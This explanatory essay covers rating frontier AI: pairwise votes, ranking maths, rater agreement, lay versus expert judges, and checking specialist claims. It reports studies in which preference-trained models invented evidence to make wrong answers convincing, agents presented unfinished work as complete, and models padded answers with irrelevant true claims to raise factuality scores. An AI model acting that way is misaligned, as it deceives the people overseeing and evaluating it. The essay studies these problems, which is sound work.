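# Who is qualified to rate frontier AI: checking specialist facts, long reasoning and agents' work

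## What did raters do when the task was to pick the better of two answers?

A rater is a person who judges the output of an AI system. Developers need raters because much of what a language model writes, such as an explanation or a cover letter, has no single correct form that a program could compare it with. Companies and outside groups use some of the judgements to measure whether a new model is better than the old one or a competitor's. Developers use others to train a model to produce more of what raters liked. In practice the two uses overlap. LMArena, which runs the best-known public ranking, tells its voters that their preferences have already changed how laboratories train models and which models they release.

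For several years, most rating work consisted of pairwise preferences, which are judgements of which of two outputs is better. OpenAI's InstructGPT and the website Chatbot Arena set this pattern. Neither sought specialist raters, meaning people with tested or certified knowledge of the output's field. Many projects relied on crowdworkers, whom a company recruits online without requiring such knowledge.

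The rater reads two models' answers to the same prompt side by side, without seeing the models' names, and votes. On Chatbot Arena, a free site that opened in spring 2023, the visitor also writes the prompt. According to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Chatbot Arena*, the site draws two models, and the visitor can keep chatting with both until one seems better. The visitor then votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote, and a filter removes conversations that mention a model or its maker, because voters who know the brand may vote for it.

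### From votes to a ranking

One vote is weak evidence, and models do not all meet the same opponents, so simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to face weak ones. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every model a score and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the scores of models A and B. Fitting the formula means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so one model's score can be set to zero.

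Suppose A beats B in 60 votes out of 100, B beats C in 70 out of 100, and nobody has compared A with C. The odds of A over B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. The odds of B over C are 70 to 30, or about 2.33, with a logarithm of about 0.85. If C's score is 0, then B's is about 0.85 and A's is about 1.25. By the formula, A should beat C about 78 times in 100.

Leaderboards print these scores on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. A's lead over C would be about 218 points. Real gaps at the top are much smaller. In ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the site's rankings, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led at the end of November with 1527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was thirtieth with 1482. With that 45-point lead, Gemini should win about 56 of every 100 votes between the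 two. The second-place model was only 7 points behind the first, with margins of error of 5 and 10 points, so either could be ahead.

Separating models this close takes many votes, so Chatbot Arena's algorithm favors the pair for which one more vote would narrow the uncertainty most. In a simulation that Chiang and colleagues built on 213,576 past votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. It saved few votes when estimating the scores themselves, needing 16,400 instead of 17,200.

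### Who the early raters were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. It recruited them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). A screening test measured how sensitive applicants were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted potentially harmful outputs, not subject knowledge. The researchers then wrote detailed instructions and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

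To collect more comparisons per sitting, OpenAI had the contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers used these to train a reward model, which assigns a number to any answer. The difference between two answers' numbers represents the log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other, which is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to answers instead of models. OpenAI then trained the main model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. In the final comparison, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues said the model now matched the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than human values in general.

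Some later methods train directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, and the choice of raters now matters more. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which about 1,000 carefully selected examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialist field. With so few examples, a handful of people can shape the result.

By contrast, Chatbot Arena let anyone vote, without testing them first. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), LMSYS, the group that created the site, grew out of a collaboration between several universities, including Berkeley and Stanford. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, 77% of them on conversations in English. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers curious about new models. They also tried a statistical check for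 users whose votes looked abnormal, such as one who typed "hi" a hundred times.

In June 2026, the site, now called Arena, reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes a separate ranking, opened in November 2025, which includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company has also ranked models with reward models, software that predicts votes from its users' past preferences.

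### Why the format suited its time

Raters could judge much of an answer's quality just by reading it. In the Arena data of January 2024, the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns and the average answer ran to 269 tokens, or about 200 words, so a voter could read both answers in a couple of minutes. OpenAI's prompts were mostly everyday writing, with 46% asking for some piece of text and another 11% for ideas, and a reader needs no training to pick the better of two bedtime stories. Arena's voters had also written the prompts themselves, so they knew what they wanted. OpenAI's contractors had to guess what a stranger wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues admitted that the contractors might guess wrong.

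Nobody had to prepare a rubric or a reference answer either. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a rater scores one output. Chiang and colleagues avoided rubrics because they doubted that so many strangers would apply one consistently, though that doesn't settle whether specialists should use them. A reference answer is the answer that an evaluation treats as correct. Exam-style tests need one for every question, but none exists for a poem or a holiday plan.

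There is also much later evidence that comparisons between answers stay stable while other judgments change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose even within individual voters, though the study identified voters by network address. In 2024, when the data are densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change. People came to expect more from an acceptable answer, but their preferences between answers stayed the same. Pass or fail marks from 2023 are therefore hard to compare with those from 2024, but preferences from 2023 keep most of their meaning.

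Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley judge 160 Arena battles again and check the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. At that rate, checking all 240,000 votes would have taken 12,000 to 20,000 hours. Skipping the fact-check looked acceptable, since ordinary voters agreed with the students on 73% to 83% of battles, and the students agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. Most of the gap came from factual errors that voters had overlooked.

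The same study tried a model judge, a language model used in place of a human rater. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the graduate students on 76% to 81% of battles, about as often as the public did. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends such judges as a scalable way to approximate human preferences, which are very expensive to collect.

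### How to measure whether raters agree

The InstructGPT contractors gave the same judgement on the same item 72.6% of the time, a measure known as inter-rater agreement. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, which suggests that the raters' consistency did not come from the screening.

Raw agreement can mislead, however, when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two raters who pass nearly everything will agree often even if neither reads the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

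κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For example, two raters might judge the same 100 items. Both pass the same 80 and fail the same 6. They disagree on the other 14, where each rater fails 7 that the other passes.

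| | Rater 2 passes | Rater 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 passes | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| Rater 1 fails | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The raters agree on 86 items, so pₒ is 0.86. Each passes 87% of items. By chance, both would pass an item with probability 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.757, and both would fail it with probability 0.13 × 0.13, or about 0.017. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.774, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.38. If each rater had passed half the items, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

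In a pairwise vote without ties, either answer may win, so raters would agree by chance about 50% of the time. If so, the InstructGPT contractors' 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, which is stronger agreement than the 86% in the table represents. When an evaluation moves from votes to pass or fail marks, the percentage goes up, but the raters may be agreeing less once chance is taken into account.

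Jafari and colleagues cite a review of the major papers on training from human feedback, most of which gave no agreement statistics in their methods. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) ran simulations on ratings of toxic speech, offensive content and similar material, and found that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item, rather than the customary one to five. Their data concern matters of opinion, so the number may not carry over to questions with a right answer.

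### What a vote leaves out

Much of the effort in evaluation now goes into checking specialist facts, long reasoning and agents' work. In each case, the rater has to establish something that reading two answers side by side may not reveal.

Checking specialist facts is the closest to the old format. The rater has to decide whether an answer is true, which may take a source or training that the reader lacks. Raters usually check atomic claims, which are single statements taken from a longer answer that can each be checked separately. When Arena added a factuality score to its rankings in July 2026, it explained that checking claims by hand is slow and that votes may not always reflect the facts. It used software to extract and check more than 2 million claims. Answers in its text ranking contained five claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true, or about two false claims for every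 three answers. In a preference vote, the rater also has to pick one answer, call a tie or reject both, whereas the truth of a claim does not depend on what the other model wrote.

With long reasoning, the rater judges the reasoning trace, the written steps by which a model reaches its answer. A rater choosing between two answers can stop reading as soon as one looks better, but someone checking a proof has to check every step, because one invalid step can invalidate an argument that reads well, and a bad argument can still end in a correct result.

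Raters have far more to look at when they judge agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a job over many turns. They have both the trajectory (the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results) and the end state (the condition of the files, database or other environment when the agent stops). In a week of use that Arena analysed in 2026, sessions averaged about 16 tool calls, and roughly a third of recent sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input in the last turn. Two such sessions are too long to read side by side. For its agent ranking, Arena replaced pairwise votes with signals from single sessions, such as whether the user marked the task a success and how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command. Arena also found that some agents presented unfinished work as complete when they could have disclosed it. Such an agent's closing message may look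 the same as that of one that finished the job, so the rater has to open the files to check.

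## When do ratings by non-specialists go wrong?

Raters who don't know a subject may judge an answer's facts by how clearly it is written and how complete it looks. Many evaluations have used raters who could make this mistake. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) cites a survey of research on machine-written text in which only 28% of the studies used experts in the field.

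The usual remedy, taking the majority verdict of several people, works if each rater is right more often than wrong and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Questions that need specialist knowledge can break both conditions.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose five people judge whether a claim is true, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right when at least three of them are. There are ten ways to pick the three who are right, five ways to pick four, and one way for all five to be right, so the chance of a correct majority is

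10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.7, the terms come to about 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, and the majority is right about 84% of the time. If p is 0.4, they come to about 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the majority is right only about 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. Larger groups go further in the same direction:

| Chance that one rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
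|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Using more raters can make up for some lack of knowledge. The majority vote of nine independent raters who are each right 70% of the time is about as accurate as one specialist who is right 90% of the time. But to know that the nine are right 70% of the time, a company has to test them on claims it already knows to be true or false, and in a specialist field someone with specialist knowledge has to supply those claims.

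On a true-or-false question, a person who guesses is right half the time. Raters fall to 40% only if something draws them towards the wrong answer.

### Why raters make the same mistakes

A popular misconception makes errors correlated, since many raters hold the same false belief. Suppose that a fifth of the claims in a batch touch on a misconception, and that each rater judges 10% of these correctly and 85% of the rest. Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.85). If the raters' errors were independent, a majority of five would be right on about 84% of the claims. With the shared misconceptions, it is right on about 78%, and adding raters cannot raise that above 80%, because the majority will nearly always get the misconceptions wrong.

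High agreement makes the problem harder to notice. In this example, all five raters give the same wrong verdict on 59% of the misconception claims and the same right verdict on only 44% of the others. If an evaluator kept only the unanimous verdicts because they seemed safest, a quarter of them would be wrong.

Models can pick up common misconceptions from text that people have written, and raters may share them. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models on questions that invite common falsehoods, and the largest models of the GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J families did worse than the smaller ones. Those models are now old, but whenever a model repeats a popular error, a rater who believes the error will pass that answer and may fail another model for getting it right.

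Explanations and sources can also affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model. They varied whether the model's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to rely on the answer, even when it was wrong. Sources made them less likely to rely on wrong answers. So did explanations that contradicted themselves, but that result rests on only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers.

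*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* reviews work in which specialists noticed contradictions, invented citations and failures to combine sources properly. An attentive lay reader can catch a contradiction within an answer, but catching an invented citation usually means looking it up, and judging whether an answer has combined its sources properly means knowing what they say.

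Some evidence suggests that lay people do better than this. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about common health problems, such as heartburn, chest pain and a child's high fever. Ten contained accurate advice and five contained inaccurate advice. Between 11% and 36% of people judged each piece of inaccurate advice to be accurate. But in all 15 conversations, more people judged the advice correctly than incorrectly, so a vote would have got every one right. People trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less than the accurate advice on a seven-point scale, and whether the wording was confident or tentative made little difference.

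This survey is close to the easiest case for a lay rater, because Denecke and Gabarron chose health problems they expected participants to understand easily. They labelled the advice as accurate or inaccurate themselves, without having a clinician check the labels. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident whichever wording it used, so the survey hardly tested how people react to one that sounds unsure.

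### Two comparisons with specialists

Most people would probably feel able to judge whether a message is supportive. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested how well crowdworkers do this in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They used 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers answered the same 21 questions, from four rating schemes, about each conversation. One question was how far the supporter had encouraged the other person to say more.

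The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Median agreement was 0.58 among the experts and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts. The crowdworkers did better than the experts' median on only one question, whether a reply expressed warmth, compassion or concern.

The crowdworkers' ratings were also too high, with higher average scores than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. In one of the four schemes, crowdworkers found strong signs that the supporter understood the other person's feelings in 50% of conversations, while the experts found them in 20%. In 48% of the conversations where experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker read it as validating or understanding, whereas no two experts ever disagreed in this way. One of these dismissive replies began "Yea, we all wish things were different".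 The experts thought it brushed the person's trouble aside by treating it as something everyone goes through.

Averaging ratings cancels out errors in opposite directions, but it can't remove a shared tendency to be generous. Kumar and colleagues found that the crowd's mean rating agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed among themselves. In one dataset, even after an hour of training, crowdworkers fell short of the experts on the simple question of whether a reply tried to explore the other person's feelings. The experts had little or no training in the rating schemes, so with more practice they might have agreed more closely with each other and widened the gap.

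A second comparison concerns medical advice, where a wrong verdict could do more harm. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum and had three models answer each one. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The two groups rated different qualities, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the averages.

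| Quality | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm, lower is better (physicians) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthiness (lay people) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Actionability (lay people) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding (lay people) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

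The physicians rated ChatGPT about half a point higher than Gemini on accuracy, but the lay ratings of the two models' trustworthiness differed by only 0.15, which is within the margins of error. Someone who had only the lay trust ratings would conclude that the models were about equally reliable. On actionability, meaning whether the advice gave clear steps to take, the lay people ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did for accuracy, and the gaps were larger. Perhaps the more complete answers contained more steps. Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings in general as showing little separation, which isn't quite right for actionability.

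Lay people's trust in an answer was a poor guide to its accuracy. For Gemini's answers, trust rose with the physicians' accuracy ratings (a correlation of 0.47), but for Claude's and ChatGPT's the two were almost unrelated (0.12 and 0.03). These figures are rough because they rest on 30 answers per model.

The agreement statistics would not have shown which group to believe. Afolabi and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in a panel's average scores comes from real differences between the answers. It was 0.49 for the five physicians and 0.50 for the ten lay people. Averaging over more people removes more noise, and correcting for panel size gives about 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single lay person. Both are low, and the physicians were only moderately consistent even as a panel, so the results of this small study should be treated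 with caution.

### When a wrong answer is persuasive

The gap between sounding right and being right grows when developers train a model on the features that raters reward. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example. The researchers trained small open models on conversations with ChatGPT to see how closely a cheap copy could match the original. On 255 prompts, 71 crowdworkers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. Three people rated each pair, and by majority vote they judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

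Tests of factual knowledge gave very different results. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training had mostly changed the model's style. GPT-4 judged that 98% of its answers had an authoritative tone, up from 57%. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy did so 81% of the time, up from 13%. One copy explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with the same kind of introduction, list and summary as ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong.

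The crowdworkers were partly right, since the copies had become much better at following instructions and Gudibande and colleagues had asked for ratings of overall quality. They had also removed coding questions because crowdworkers could not review them reliably. Still, three ratings per item did not reveal the loss of factual accuracy.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human preferences makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people judge each model's outputs from before and after the training.

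For the passages, 35 raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could see the passage and the model's argument for its choice. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers counted false positives, which are wrong outputs that raters accept as right.

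| Task | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct hardly more often than before. At a false-positive rate of 65.1%, a rater rejects a wrong answer about 35% of the time. By the formula above, a majority of five raters would reject it only 23% of the time, even if they made their mistakes independently.

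The trained model invented evidence that raters found more convincing, including statistics, and defended its wrong answers more consistently. Many of the wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds against 540, so they had not become careless.

The passage raters were experienced readers, and many were teachers, writers or editors, but they had too little time to make much use of their knowledge of the subject. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read.

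In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the earlier paper's main conclusion. They found that the original code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases, and that the reward model never saw the passage. A model trained this way can learn to sound right but has little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the effect disappeared.

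This seriously weakens the claim that standard preference training makes models misleading. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, and their criticism does not account for those results. Before the disputed training, raters with the passage in front of them already accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers. They accepted even more from a model that had learned to argue well without knowing the answer, regardless of how it learned to do so.

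### The rule for Gemini's raters

Companies don't always let raters decline a question that is beyond them. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rated the output of Google's Gemini models. Earlier guidelines told raters to skip prompts if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new ones reportedly told them not to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required special consent forms.

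One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the work to someone better suited. Google replied that raters also judge style, format and other factors. It said the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, helped measure how well its systems were working.

Google's defence is reasonable for style and format, since a person with no medical training can tell whether an answer about a rare disease is badly laid out. The risk is that someone later counts a layout score as a judgement of the whole answer, in which case a fluent but wrong answer could get a good mark. The note helps only if whoever uses the score takes it into account. Collecting many such ratings would not solve the problem, for the reasons given in the majority calculation.

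### What ordinary users judge better

Clarity depends on the reader, so a specialist may be the wrong person to judge it. Afolabi and colleagues gave their lay raters this example of advice that is hard to follow: "Your cardiac preload is likely reduced, impairing ventricular filling". A physician might see nothing wrong with it. Of the three models, the one physicians rated most accurate was also the one lay people found hardest to understand. ChatGPT's answers that scored higher for accuracy tended to score lower for ease of understanding (a correlation of −0.37). If physicians alone had chosen the best model, patients might have got more accurate advice that fewer of them could follow.

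Experts can also misjudge how a message feels to the person who receives it. In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. The crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of the nine qualities, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the people who asked for support may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make them appear to agree. Even so, an evaluator who wants to know whether people felt understood has good reason to ask them, since an expert's score measures something different.

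There may be no specialist to ask about personal preferences, such as tone of voice. When a developer wants to know what its users like, extra raters help show how much tastes vary.

Lay people are also the right raters when the question is what the public would believe. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, 36% of lay participants accepted as accurate a conversation that gave wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision. A clinician could have identified the error but could not have shown how many lay people would miss it.

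## How does a specialist check the facts in a technical answer?

A specialist splits a technical answer into individual claims, decides which of them matter, finds an authoritative source for each, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The specialist then looks for what the answer left out and checks whether its true statements apply to the specific case.

An invented example can show which of these steps need a specialist. A woman writes that her 82-year-old mother has just learned she has type 2 diabetes. Her mother's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, is 1.3 mg/dL, and she will have a CT scan with contrast dye next week. The woman asks whether her mother can start metformin, a common diabetes drug. A model answers yes and makes six claims.

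| Claim in the answer | Verdict | Could a careful non-specialist with a search engine have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Metformin reduces the sugar that the liver releases | Supported | No fault |
| 2. The kidneys clear metformin from the body | Supported | No fault |
| 3. Metformin is safe for women whose creatinine is below 1.4 mg/dL | Contradicted: the rule is out of date | Perhaps, by checking the date of the rule |
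| 4. It often causes nausea or diarrhoea at first | Supported | No fault |
| 5. Taking it with food eases these effects | Supported | No fault |
| 6. The slow-release tablet lowers the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood (with a link to a trial) | Unverifiable: the trial counted only stomach complaints | Yes, by opening the trial |
| Missing: a warning about the scan | Omission | Only by thinking to search for the drug and the scan together |

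Each fault requires different knowledge. Claim 6 needs someone to look up a fact, claim 3 needs someone who knows which source currently governs, and the scan warning needs someone who knows what is missing.

### Splitting the answer and choosing what to check

Raters split answers into separate claims because a single sentence can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted 4.4 facts in the average ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Each claim has to make sense by itself. "It is safe below 1.4" does not, because the reader can't tell which drug or patients it refers to. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about the news, also requires that a claim contain only one assertion, be specific enough to verify and keep the meaning it had in the answer.

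Splitting an answer into separate claims rarely needs a specialist, or even a person. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

Splitting an answer into separate claims loses the connections between them. A doctor might tell a patient to stop a drug before a scan and restart it after a kidney test. If each claim is checked separately, the advice can pass even when the answer gives the steps in the wrong order. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that no flat list of true-or-false checks can express order or grouping. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem by judging whole sentences with the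 full report at hand, and a sentence fails if any part of it fails.

Choosing which claims to check matters more as answers get longer. Huang and colleagues studied research reports written by AI, which can contain hundreds of claims. A specialist may need hours to settle one claim, so the researchers drew 40 from each report, favouring important and risky ones. In the metformin answer, the advice depends on claim 3, because the "yes" is wrong if the rule is wrong, whereas deleting claim 1 would not change what the daughter does.

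### Finding the source that governs

The error in claim 3 is hard to catch because the claim used to be right. Until 2016, American drug labels ruled out metformin for women with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL or more. That year the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced this limit with one based on eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, which laboratories calculate from creatinine, age and sex. It advised doctors not to start the drug when eGFR is between 30 and 45. The mother's eGFR is about 41, so the 2016 advice is against starting her on metformin, although the old limit would have allowed it.

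A non-specialist who searches for "metformin creatinine 1.4" may well find an older page that confirms the claim. To catch the error, they would have to suspect that the rule had changed, find the regulator's notice and put the mother's figures into an eGFR calculator. None of this is difficult for someone who already knows that the limit now depends on eGFR.

An answer can match its cited source and still be wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that the source may be outdated, disputed or picked to suit the argument. Min and colleagues defined accuracy as support from a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia. That works for biographies of well-documented people, but in medicine or law, choosing the source is a large part of the specialist's job.

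Checking only that a cited legal source exists may miss most citation errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 1,042 questions without web access. On a subset of 350 questions, a model judge examined 5,140 citations of numbered laws, articles and rulings. It judged 53.2% correct, while 45.2% cited a real source that did not support the claim and 1.6% cited a source that did not exist. A rater who checked only for existence would have approved more than 98% of the citations, including nearly all the wrong ones. A legal expert and two students individually checked the cited sources in a sample and agreed with 91% of the judge's flags for wrong or invented citations.

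About 90% of GPT-5.4's citations were correct, compared with 23% for the weakest model. The hardest questions depended on exact and often recent facts, such as who wrote a 2025 ruling or which article of a 2022 law on conciliation applied. A model that can search the web should do better on these questions, though it still has to work out which article of a law applies.

An answer's relevance was almost no help in judging whether it was correct. Software scored each of the 11,055 free-text answers for how directly it addressed the question and for how well it agreed with an expert's reference answer. The correlation between the two scores was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Every model averaged between 0.73 and 0.82 for relevance, but none averaged more than 0.45 for correctness. Because the scores came from software, the result doesn't measure how often lay readers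 are fooled. But it means that a rater can learn almost nothing about whether an answer gets the law right from whether it is on topic.

### Supported, contradicted or unverifiable

In the invented trial behind claim 6, researchers counted cases of nausea and diarrhoea and did not study lactic acidosis. A patient reader could find this out from the trial's summary. Raters tend to agree on the narrow question of whether a source supports a claim. In *DEER* (2025), two raters with a master's degree or equivalent experience judged 100 claims against their cited sources, with a kappa of 0.80. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two human annotators and a model judge labelled 70 clinical claims paired with quotations, and each pair of raters agreed on 89% to 91% of them.

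Judging whether a claim is true is harder. Wilde and colleagues had specialists with fact-checking experience judge claims from news answers, and their agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. The specialists disagreed mostly about how strictly to read a claim. One claim was that most states openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure, and raters could reasonably differ over how much evidence "most states" requires.

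The rules for doubtful cases also change the result. Wilde and colleagues told raters to mark a claim true unless evidence clearly contradicted it. Under that rule, claim 6 would pass, because nobody has shown that the slow-release tablet doesn't lower the risk. Huang and colleagues labeled inconclusive claims separately but counted them as unsupported when scoring software, so claim 6 would fail. Two evaluations can therefore report different accuracy for the same answer without either containing a mistake.

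Many technical claims cannot be verified with the evidence at hand. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts checked five medical claims against the same evidence. They found no relevant abstract in 20 of the 25 judgements, including all five judgements on three of the claims. It helps to ask raters to report when they are unsure. In *VeriTrail* (2025), freelancers checked claims against source articles. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 on claims where nobody reported uncertainty and 0.38 on the rest.

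### Why the formula misses omissions

The usual summary of a claim check is precision:

precision = supported claims / all claims

The metformin answer scores 4/6, or 67%. If the model had left out claims 3 and 6, it would have scored 100% while telling the daughter nothing about her mother's kidneys. A warning about the scan would change the score only if it added a claim. That warning is important because the FDA advises patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60 to stop metformin at or before a scan with iodine-based dye, and doctors to check the kidneys again 48 hours later. Min and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a model could raise its score by stating fewer facts.

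Measuring omissions requires recall, the share of the needed facts that the answer contains, and so a list of what it should have contained. One shortcut is to set a target number of facts, K, and calculate

recall = min(1, supported claims / K)

Evaluators then combine precision and recall in their harmonic mean, called F1. With K set to 6, the metformin answer has a recall and an F1 of 67%. If the model adds that metformin comes as a tablet and that cheap generic versions exist, precision rises to 6/8, recall to 100% and F1 to 86%. The answer is no safer, but its score rises because K sets the number of facts without specifying which ones the patient needs.

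Models pad answers in this way when training rewards it. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retested five methods of training models to be more accurate. One method gave credit for any supported claim, and 36% of the biographies its model wrote contained true but irrelevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods whose models wrote long answers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes comparing answers with a list of reference facts weighted by relevance and importance. The scan warning would then count for more than the advice about food, provided that whoever wrote and weighted the list knew to include the warning.

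An answer can lose more points for what it leaves out than for what it gets wrong. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, which pairs each question with physicians' scoring criteria. A model judge gave the summaries 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness. Even among the lost accuracy points, 89% came from missing content and 11% from stated errors.

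Knowing which error to expect also helped in finding it. Judged on a general criterion, 93.4% of the summaries contained no factual errors. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to watch for, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The summary made such a claim in 22.2% of these cases, and in 28% of those where it had passed the general check.

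Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported about 57% of the cited statements in the summaries, but summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate by the physicians' criteria (a correlation of 0.01). A rater who checks only the links, or only the claims, can therefore miss faults that the other check would find.

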